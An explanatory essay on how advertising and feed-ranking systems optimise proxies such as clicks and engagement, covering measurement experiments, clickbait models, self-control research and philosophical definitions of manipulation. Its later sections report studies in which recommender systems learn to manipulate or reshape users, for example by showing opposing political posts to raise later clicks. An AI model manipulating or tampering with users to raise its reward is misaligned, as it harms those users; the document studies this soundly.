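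Such experiments have to be very large. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the ads. The typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If half the price of each sale is profit, a 25 per cent return requires 35 cents of extra sales per person. The average person spent $7 with the retailer during the campaign, but the standard deviation was $75, because purchases were rare and often large. Seeing the ads would explain about five millionths of the variation in sales. An experiment with 2 million people would probably detect this effect, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74 per cent of the time.

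According to a World Bank blog post on the study, only 10 of the 25 experiments had enough statistical power to detect whether the ads had any effect, and only three could distinguish a return of zero from one of 50 per cent. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide.

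Comparing people who saw an ad with people who didn't is cheaper but much less reliable. If an ad costs half a cent to show and each sale earns $30, the ad breaks even if it causes one sale per 6,000 showings. Lewis and Rao calculate that if the people it reaches were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than the people it doesn't reach, that gap would be 600 times as large as the ad's effect. Ten points is a big gap for most products, but even a tenth of a point would be six times the effect.

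Gordon and colleagues ran into this problem on Facebook when they tried to do without a control group. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes how Amazon divides credit for a sale among the ads a shopper encountered, a task known as attribution. Amazon treats randomised experiments as the ground truth but considers them too noisy and too coarse to use alone, so it combines them with machine-learning models. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) similarly uses occasional experiments to correct fast, detailed attribution figures.

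*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) proposes turning every audience an advertiser targets into an experiment, so that evidence builds up during normal business. Comparing total sales between random groups avoids having to credit each sale to a particular ad or shop. The accumulated experiments would then be used to train a model that predicts effects on individuals. All three methods still rely on a model's estimates between experiments, so they give the advertiser a better proxy rather than a direct measure of the target.

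### Adversarial: creators who write for the ranking

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the optimiser creates the problem by offering a reward, which they call cobra effects. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A platform that gives engaging content a larger audience is in a similar position to those authorities. Advertisers, including scammers, have a comparable incentive to seek clicks, because a higher predicted click rate makes their ads cheaper to run.

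Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model the contest between creators as a game. Each creator makes one item and decides how much effort to put into quality and how much clickbait to use. In the simplest version:

user's benefit = quality − clickbait/*t* + α

engagement = quality + clickbait

creator's cost = quality + γ × clickbait

Here *t* is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement through clickbait takes less effort. The platform shows the most engaging item among those that give the user a benefit of at least zero. A creator earns 1 when the platform shows their item.

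If all users have the same tolerance and clickbait costs something to produce, items with more clickbait also have more quality in equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Creators therefore don't specialise in one or the other. Suppose *t* = 1 and α = 1. A creator who uses 1.2 units of clickbait needs 0.2 units of quality to keep the user from leaving, and one who uses 1.5 needs 0.5. The second item has more of both, so it gets more engagement and wins the recommendation. The user's benefit is zero in either case, because creators add only enough quality to keep the user from leaving.

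If the platform instead picks at random from the acceptable items, effort no longer improves a creator's chances, so creators make none and each user gets the basic benefit of α = 1. Users do worse under engagement ranking whether or not clickbait takes effort, and they get no benefit at all if it takes none. This result requires that users have equal tolerance and that α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get zero benefit under both methods. In a related version with two levels of tolerance, either method can be better for users.

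The model leaves out an important benefit of ranking, which is matching people with subjects that interest them, because its users differ only in their tolerance for clickbait. A real feed that picked posts at random would bury a cousin's holiday photos under millions of strangers' posts. On the other hand, the model's users can tell in advance whether an item is worth their time, so they avoid the disappointments that make clickbait annoying.

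Immorlica and colleagues also find that, for users with equal tolerance, the average quality of what people see falls when clickbait takes more effort to make. Creators still need clickbait to compete, so they put more effort into it and less into quality. Publishing a secret formula might therefore improve quality, if creators have to spend effort working out what it rewards.

Immorlica and colleagues tested whether quality and clickbait are correlated, using a survey in which 1,730 people rated tweets from their own Twitter feeds. They used a tweet's anger as a measure of clickbait and its number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, but it was not significant for non-political tweets in the chronological feed. This is weak support for a link between quality and clickbait. The correlations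 are small, and likes are themselves a form of engagement, so the same pattern would appear if anger attracted likes and had nothing to do with quality.

### When a proxy survives strong optimisation

In the example with normal noise, the platform gains by having more ads to choose from. The top-scoring ad out of a million scores about 6.9 and has an expected value of about 3.4, compared with an expected value of 2.3 for the top-scoring ad out of 1,000. Among the very highest scorers, the correlation between score and value falls towards zero, but the expected value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern *benign*.

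For normal variables, the expected value of a high scorer is roughly

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × score

where *a* is the variance of the value, *b* is the variance of the noise, and *c* is the covariance between them, which is positive if they tend to rise together. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. It is positive whenever *a* + *c* is positive, which is also the condition for score and value to have a positive correlation in the first place. So if everything is normal, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with its target remains worth optimising, however hard the system pushes.

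Normality is not essential. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the value has a heavier tail than the noise, the proxy becomes an excellent guide among the highest-scoring items. This could happen if a few ads are far better than the rest and errors stay moderate. The opposite pattern is dangerous. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the least valuable items tend to have the largest errors, and optimising the proxy drives the value down to its minimum. An ad market would resemble this if the least valuable ads had the most exaggerated scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave the study of tails in real applications to future research.

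These favourable results also apply only to selection from a fixed set of items. They depend on the relationship between score and value still holding at the extremes, and on nobody writing new ads to exploit the score. They don't cover an intervention like eBay's, where buying more clicks didn't bring more sales.

### When the proxy serves its owner well

When a platform charges by the click, the number of clicks is a very good guide to this quarter's revenue. The platform earns money even from clicks that users regret, so its interests conflict with theirs, and a more accurate click model may make the conflict worse. One way to distinguish such a conflict from a Goodhart failure is to ask whether the system's owner, knowing all the consequences, would want a different proxy.

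eBay's experiments showed that clicks on its ads were a poor proxy for sales, which gave it a reason to buy fewer of them. Search engines were paid for each click, so clicks had worked for them as a proxy for revenue, at least until eBay ran the experiments.

The same distinction limits what the theorem about omitted attributes implies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a designer who cares about diversity and community well-being but leaves them out of the proxy. If a company cares only about ad revenue and its proxy measures ad revenue, the proxy omits nothing the company wants, so the theorem predicts no loss for the company, even if its users fare badly.

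Both situations occur in the clickbait game. When all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality would, but users are worse off. When users' tolerances differ widely, each creator may aim at a narrow group and invest little in quality. In some of these cases, engagement ranking produces less engagement than ranking by quality would, so the platform would serve its own goal better by rewarding quality, if it could measure it. A platform makes a similar mistake when it maximises this quarter's clicks and drives people away, which is one reason to use longer-term metrics.

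## Why engagement is not the same as what people want

Platforms accused of chasing clicks at their users' expense can reasonably reply that people keep coming back. This reply relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that people's choices show what they want, and may show it more reliably than what they say.

### The case from retention

A single click is weak evidence of what someone wants, because people have to open an item before they can judge it. Returning to an app is stronger evidence, since someone who has used it every day for two years knows what an evening on it is like and could delete it in seconds. If a ranking change brings such people back more often, it seems natural to conclude that they prefer the new feed.

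*Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023), a note for the Integrity Institute, supports this conclusion with figures from experiments that compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. In the long run, engagement ranking typically raises the number of daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by 10 to 99 per cent. When Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

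According to Cunningham, executives care most about retention, meaning whether people keep using the service, and would sacrifice a good deal of engagement for it. This is one reason Facebook penalises clickbait. In most cases, experiments confirmed that showing less clickbait brought people back more often. YouTube's change from clicks to watch time likewise reduced clicks at first and raised retention later.

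Platforms have also asked users directly, with questions such as "was this worth your time?" In Cunningham's experience, the answers to most such questions correlate closely with engagement. Users are often fairly positive even about material the company would rather not show, such as hyper-partisan politics. An engineer can therefore reply that critics who call these posts bad for users are imposing their own taste.

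But people may return for reasons other than liking what they get, such as impulse, habit, or having all their friends there.

### One user with two selves

A guest at a party empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of a feed. They assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to make people happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed.

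Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *Value* (*v*) is the average benefit of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
- *Span* (*q*) is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
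- *Moreishness* (*p*) is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop.
- The *outside option* (*W*) is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time one item takes.

A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is interested and gains *v* − *W* per item, for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then it has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings no benefit. Adding the two parts gives

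expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't open it if the expected utility is negative.

Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness | Items viewed per session | User's utility |
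|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 10/11 (about 0.91) | 0 | 0 |

When sessions grow from 5 items to 14, the platform counts this as success, but the user loses nine tenths of the benefit. A small further change in the same direction makes the user quit altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users. They also prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility.

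The model partly supports the argument from retention. Since the reflective self decides whether to open the app, a return visit shows that the user expects to gain something. Extra moreishness alone can't attract more visitors. So if the model is right about why people open an app, the rise in daily users that Cunningham reports suggests that engagement ranking gives at least some people better content than a chronological feed does. But a return visit doesn't show how much the user gains, since the user in the fourth row still comes back for a tenth of the original benefit.

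Engagement and utility can also diverge for reasons other than moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the most engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value, or both. If it is no more moreish, only a longer span can explain the longer sessions. A longer span with the same or higher value would also have made the user better off, so the value must be lower.

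A long series of repair videos has this second problem when one short video would have done. Suppose the content has no moreishness, so the impulsive self plays no part and the user stays because the job isn't finished yet. With *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, the user watches 5 items and gets a utility of 10. With *v* = 1.3 and *q* = 0.95, the user watches 20 items but gets a utility of only 6.

Engagement can also be a good proxy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement reduces the user's utility only slightly. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05, every item's value lies within 0.1 of 3, and a user shown the best content for them consumes 5 items and gets a utility of 10. Their formula then limits the loss of utility to about 1.2. But a platform can't tell from session length alone whether its content is valuable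 or just moreish, because both can lengthen sessions.

### Time people would rather not have spent

In the model, users intend to view 1/(1 − *q*) items and end up viewing *p*/(1 − *p*) more, so the gap between intended and actual use measures moreishness. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated something close to this gap. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

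A randomly chosen group could use the app to set themselves daily limits. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override it at once. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set ones that constrained them and were still using them in the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the group spent 22 minutes a day (16 per cent) less on the six services than the control group. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks' access to the limits. They would have no reason to pay for a way to restrain their behaviour if it always matched what they wanted.

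The second treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, another randomly chosen group of participants earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, they still used the services 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less over the three weeks after that. Using an app today therefore makes people use it more later. People are glad of some habits, but habit also means that each lapse of self-control increases later use.

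Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is less certain than the 22 minutes observed directly, because it depends on assumptions about demand and how fast habits fade. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, and its surveys had guided the volunteers through setting limits. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimate rose.

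Individuals differ widely from the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They estimate that the excess use costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users, whereas estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. On these figures, a large part of the time people spend does not reflect what they want, but they could still be better off with the platform than without it, as revealed preference implies.

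### What happens when people quit

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform test that second claim. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so both groups went through the same process of leaving. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

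Those who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of the three feelings. That would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and is roughly a fifth of the average effect the paper reports for psychological interventions (0.27). The gain from leaving Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Smaller trials have given mixed results, and a pooled analysis of ten found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction.

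Leaving Facebook didn't make people feel worse, which suggests that it hadn't been making them much happier. But people who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other phone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it there. The experiment therefore mainly compares each platform with other phone apps, and provides little evidence about how people would feel if they scrolled less. Nearly all this evidence is also American. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a planned two-week experiment in 23 countries, with more than 8,000 participants.

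None of these experiments changed how a feed was ranked, so none can separate the effects of engagement ranking from those of having the app. To do that, researchers have to ask users about the posts each kind of ranking selects, as they did in an audit of Twitter.

### Using a platform and wishing it gone

The people in the deactivation experiments left while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if everyone left together. More than 1,000 American college students put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The students knew their answers could determine whether they were paid to leave, so they had a reason to answer honestly. Current users' average answers were as follows:

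| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after researchers have asked the other participants to leave for money | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row of the table shows the usual measure of a platform's value to a user, which is positive. In the last row, the value is negative. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay to have the platform switched off for everyone taking part, including themselves.

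Someone can rationally want payment to quit Instagram alone and also be willing to pay for it to disappear for everyone. Suppose using Instagram leaves a student $10 worse off than if it didn't exist, but being the only one not using it leaves her $50 worse off, because she misses the invitations and the jokes. She would need $40 to quit alone, and would pay $10 for nobody to have it. Her daily use shows only that she prefers using Instagram to being the only one who doesn't.

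Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether students just dislike technology companies by repeating the exercise with map apps, and the average value stayed large and positive. The sample is limited, however, because only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46 per cent for Instagram, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The share of users who feel trapped also depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether students would prefer a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). Among users who wanted the platform gone, the most common reason for staying was the fear of missing out.

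Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, describes a study in which people would pay far less to use a platform than they would demand to give it up. The payments people demand for quitting may therefore exaggerate what they gain from staying. The gap alone doesn't prove regret, because people often ask more for something they already have.

These results weaken the argument from retention even for people with perfect self-control. A company can keep users by making the app better or by making absence more painful, for example by telling a lapsed user how many of her friends posted that day. The company has the same commercial reason to do either.

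### A novel, a slot machine and a news report

Both addictive and merely engaging features increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more of it in future.

A woman opens a thriller at ten in the evening, meaning to read one chapter, and finishes the book at two. She will be tired at work, but she is glad she read it and buys the author's next book. Kleinberg and colleagues allow for this by letting value rise with moreishness. If *v* = 3 + *p* in the earlier example, utility peaks at about 11.5 when *p* is about 0.55, compared with 10 when *p* is zero. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.94, where utility is zero. Staying longer than planned is therefore not proof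 of harm, and a ranking that removed everything gripping would make people worse off.

When a man plays a slot machine for four hours and soon comes back, the casino's records show high engagement. But if he had asked the casino that afternoon to stop him after half an hour, those records reflect his impulses rather than what he wanted. Retention is especially weak evidence of what people want here, because people with a gambling disorder keep coming back despite the harm. Another player on the same machine may lose $40 and think it a fair price for an evening out. Any judgement of the machine therefore has to consider how many players are like the first man and how much they lose. The same applies to a feed that some people use for less than 10 minutes a day and others for more than 100.

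People may want information that makes them feel worse. Suppose a mother reads every word of a report that the local tap water contains lead, then sleeps badly and buys a filter. The report would look harmful in a survey of happiness and anxiety, although she would certainly choose to know. This limits what the deactivation experiments can prove, because feeling better is not the same as getting what one wants. She might choose in advance to see the report but not the forty alarmed posts that follow it.

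A false report of lead in the water can hold a reader's attention just as well as a true one. Cunningham compares ranking factual claims by engagement to selling apples only by how they look, which would fill the shops with attractive, bland apples. Asking readers afterwards doesn't solve this, since he finds that people often rate misinformation as informative and worth their time. Whether the report served the reader depends on whether there was lead in the water, and neither her clicks nor her survey answers can show that.

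## What counts as emotional manipulation by a ranking system

Manipulation is a more specific charge than wasting someone's evening, as a feed can, or stirring strong feelings, which an ad can do without doing anything wrong. Whether the charge fits a ranking system depends a good deal on how manipulation is defined.

Suppose a shop assistant wants a customer to buy the more expensive of two tents. If he shows her test results in which the cheaper one leaks, he is using *rational persuasion*, offering reasons she can examine for herself. If he has her old tent in the workshop and won't return it unless she buys the more expensive one, he is using *coercion*, because he narrows her options until only one makes sense. If he falsely says the cheaper tent has sold out, he is using *deception*. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats deception as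 one kind of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to steer people without their noticing. Manipulation can also rely only on true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about real recent crashes.

The assistant could also describe the night another customer spent in the cheaper tent, soaked and shivering. This story works on her feelings, but a cold, wet night is a good reason to avoid a tent, and a little fear may help her give that reason proper weight. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes a similar point about graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which may give people no new information but aren't obviously manipulative. So influence through emotion isn't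 always manipulation. Adding that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement doesn't help much, because that covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal messages if taken literally, and includes wearing a suit to a job interview if taken loosely.

### Hidden influence, faulty feelings and indifference

Susser and colleagues define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by exploiting its weak points, such as fears, desires and unreliable mental shortcuts. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. A customer who knows that a shop assistant earns a commission can discount his advice, but she can't allow for an influence she doesn't know about. Susser and colleagues think online platforms are well suited to manipulation because they collect data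 on when each person is susceptible and can adjust what that person sees in real time.

The main objection is that plenty of manipulation is obvious. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden, using guilt trips such as "After all I've done for you", which are hard to miss but often work. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt or temptation have usually tried to conceal it and failed. That reply is less convincing for nagging, since a teenager who nags for a new phone wants her parents to notice. *Autonomy and online manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019) disputes another part of the account, the claim that manipulation threatens people's capacity to make their own choices. Klenk and Hancock argue that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so a loss of autonomy needs separate evidence.

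The philosopher Robert Noggle, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, proposed a different definition in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defined manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states fall short of these standards. Fear of a wet night suits the decision about the tent, but fear of dying on a campsite in July does not, so an assistant who tries to create that fear is manipulating his customer.

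Nagging is a problem for this definition too, because it needn't produce any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle therefore widened the account to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's own better judgement. This version could cover a feed that keeps someone scrolling after she has decided to stop, even if everything in it is true and her feelings about it are reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether pressure works by inducing a mistake.

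Klenk instead looks at why the influencer chose the method. On his account, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals any reason for the target to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants. A mother's reproach is manipulative if she chose it because it works, and would have chosen it whether or not her son had neglected her. Klenk now calls this feature indifference. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he first called it carelessness but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

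These accounts differ on intent. Susser and colleagues require it, and so does Noggle's 1996 definition, under which the influencer must be trying to produce a state that he himself regards as faulty. Noggle's 2025 formula, as the encyclopedia gives it, doesn't mention intention. Klenk doesn't require an intention to mislead, and in a blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, he asks only that the influence be non-accidental. A recommender system can meet this condition, because its optimisation target explains its behaviour.

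### Four criteria for machines

Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask when an AI system might manipulate people even though its designers never meant it to. They examine four possible elements of a definition, find difficulties with each, and leave the definition open.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. For example, a recommender rewarded for watch time could gain by steering someone into a long video series that she finishes only because she has already put in so many hours. A system with such an incentive may not act on it, because it may lack the data or the capacity to learn how. An incentive isn't necessary either, since an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance.

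*Intent* would separate such accidents from a systematic pattern. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions for the European law's ban on manipulative techniques, stresses that intent doesn't require human-like reasoning. One possible test is to change the effects of the system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. If deleted selfies stopped predicting sales, an ad model would eventually stop using them, but only because the platform retrains it on new data. It's unclear whether this change counts as planning by the model or is just a result of its training. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in a machine or how much is needed for manipulation.

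*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. It is hard to decide what people need to know. They could be unaware of how a system chose an item, how engineers trained the system, or even that a system is operating. Almost every user is unaware of at least one of these, so on a loose reading every feed is covert. Asking people whether an app has changed them doesn't settle the matter, because the question may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against always relying on it. A label reading "You are seeing this ad because you deleted a photo" would make the ad less covert but could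 make it more hurtful.

*Harm* means leaving a person worse off than she would otherwise have been. To measure it, researchers need to know how she would have changed without the system, and they have to decide which changes are bad, which is especially contentious in politics. But a definition of manipulation that leaves out harm can be too broad. It could include a program that chooses maths exercises, because the program is supposed to change what pupils believe about maths, and few people would call that manipulation.

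### Four test cases

The definitions give different verdicts on the following cases. The details are invented, though the deleted selfie is modelled on allegations about Facebook.

- **The charity appeal:** a charity raising money for famine relief shows a photograph of a crying child.
- **The park headline:** a council plans to move a park fence by two metres. A news site's software tries ten headlines and keeps the one that draws the most clicks, "They're taking our park".
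- **The salesperson's ad:** a teenager deletes a selfie and sees an ad for a beauty product, because a salesperson asked the platform to show it at such moments.
- **The model's ad:** a teenager deletes a selfie and sees the same ad at the same moment, because a model found that people who delete selfies are more likely to buy.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle, 1996) | Induced mistake (Noggle, 2025) | Indifference (Klenk) |
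|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | No | No, if the photograph is fair | No, if the photograph is fair | Depends why the charity chose it |
| Park headline | No, unless an editor meant to exploit anger | No, unless an editor meant to mislead | Yes, if readers get angrier than the plan deserves | Yes |
| Salesperson's ad | Yes | Yes, if the aim was to make her dwell on her looks | Yes, if it works that way | Yes |
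| Model's ad | No | No | Yes, if it works that way | Yes |

The charity's readers know that it wants money and can see what the photograph is for. Sadness is also a fitting response to a famine. On Noggle's account, the photograph would be manipulative if the charity knew it came from a different disaster, or if the charity meant to make readers feel personally to blame. On Klenk's account, even an honest photograph is manipulative if the charity chose it only because it raised the most money in a test.

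The park headline is a doubtful case of manipulation under the criteria of Carroll, Chan and colleagues. The software has an incentive to provoke anger if anger draws clicks, and it exploits this systematically. But most readers know that news sites want clicks, even if they don't know about the other nine headlines, and the harm may be only a bad mood. The model's ad is a stronger candidate. The sale gives the system an incentive, the girl doesn't know why the ad appeared, and it may deepen her unhappiness with how she looks. Only the system's intent is seriously in doubt. The intent behind the salesperson's ad is plainly human, so the system is a tool in that case.

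The girl's experience is identical in both versions of the beauty ad, but Susser and colleagues' definition counts only the salesperson's version as manipulation. This has some appeal, because it seems odd to accuse anyone of manipulation when nobody chose to exploit her. But it would also let a company escape the charge by leaving the model to find such cues and never checking which ones it uses. The encyclopedia entry describes a middle position held by the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks it is enough that someone aims to get another person to do something and is reckless about the means. A company that wants sales and takes no care over how its model gets them would meet that condition. Once its staff learn about the correlation and decide to keep using it, the influence is intentional on almost any account.

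Klenk's definition fits the beauty ads well but may be too broad. A system that ranks only by predicted clicks is just as indifferent to reasons when it selects a plain picture of a tent with its price. If every item in an engagement-ranked feed is manipulative, the term no longer distinguishes the beauty ads from the tent ad. Klenk's defenders could reply that indifference comes in degrees, and that a platform shows some concern for reasons when it pays people to label clickbait and then demotes it.

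The choice of definition also determines what evidence an investigator needs. To establish intent, she would look for internal messages and sales requests. Under Noggle's 2025 version, she would have to find out whether the ad worked by inducing a mistake, while under Klenk's she could start with what the system optimises. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, also cited in the entry, suggests that in applied work, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable. With the model's ad, that feature is the use of a teenager's low moment to sell her something, and people can object to that without agreeing to call it manipulation.

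### Selection and shaping

The model's ad takes advantage of a feeling the girl already had. A feed could also have produced that feeling, for instance by showing her retouched faces for an hour before the ad. *Selection* means picking items that suit a user's present state, while *shaping* means changing that state or the user's preferences.

Shaping users isn't bad in itself. Someone who sees a few good cricket clips may come to love cricket and be glad of it. Shaping can also happen without any incentive, because anything people watch may change them. The worry is that a system might learn to change its users because changed users are more profitable. This risk depends partly on how far into the future its training counts rewards.

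A one-step system picks the item with the best chance of a click now. Its training gives it no credit for what the item does to later clicks. *Reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, can take the future into account. Such a system typically maximises

total reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the next item, r₂ the reward from the one after, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next item matters. If it is close to 1, the system may gain by giving up a click today to make the user easier to please tomorrow.

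*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation in which this is possible. The system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, a rule loosely based on studies of polarisation on social media. One simulated user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two types.

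A one-step system would always show her left-wing posts, which would draw 12 clicks on average. Suppose that every right-wing post raises her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, a figure invented for this example. Showing one at the start loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 to each left-wing post that follows, so if all clicks count equally, it raises the expected total when at least eight more posts are to come. Seven right-wing posts in a row would raise her chance to 75 per cent, the maximum in the simulation. Showing left-wing posts for the rest of the session would then bring the total to about 18 clicks.

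The system in the simulation learned a strategy much like this one. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed mainly right-wing posts until about halfway, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not usefully change the centrist's tastes, so it showed that user what they already preferred. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not encountered in training.

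Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering* and define it in a way that separates it from selection. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later want. If the real system would ever recommend something different from the system trained in that world, it is exploiting its power to change people. The definition doesn't require covertness or harm, so it would also cover a system that had learned to get people interested in cricket.

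A much simpler strategy, which picked sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful one, earned about as many clicks. Yet the learning system learned to tamper each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it. A platform might therefore avoid this kind of shaping without losing many clicks, but it can't assume that training will produce the harmless strategy.

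### When short-sighted training is not enough

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how the obvious precaution of training systems only on the next click can fail. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. On a platform, it can happen because users change or because some leave. If a news feed drives away everyone whose clicks are hard to predict, its predictions become more accurate even though it serves nobody better.

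Krueger and colleagues tested short-sighted learners in a simple game. At each turn the learner can cooperate, which loses it half a point immediately and gains it one point on the next turn. A learner that maximises only the present turn's points should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners now often cooperated, even though their objective did not include future points. Those that happened to cooperate scored well because they gained points from their own earlier cooperation, so the procedure copied them.

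Something similar could happen on a platform that never uses reinforcement learning. Engineers build several versions of a click model, test them on users for a few weeks and keep the one with the best results. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that this outer loop of retraining and adjustment may favour long-term manipulative strategies, even if each model predicts only the next click.

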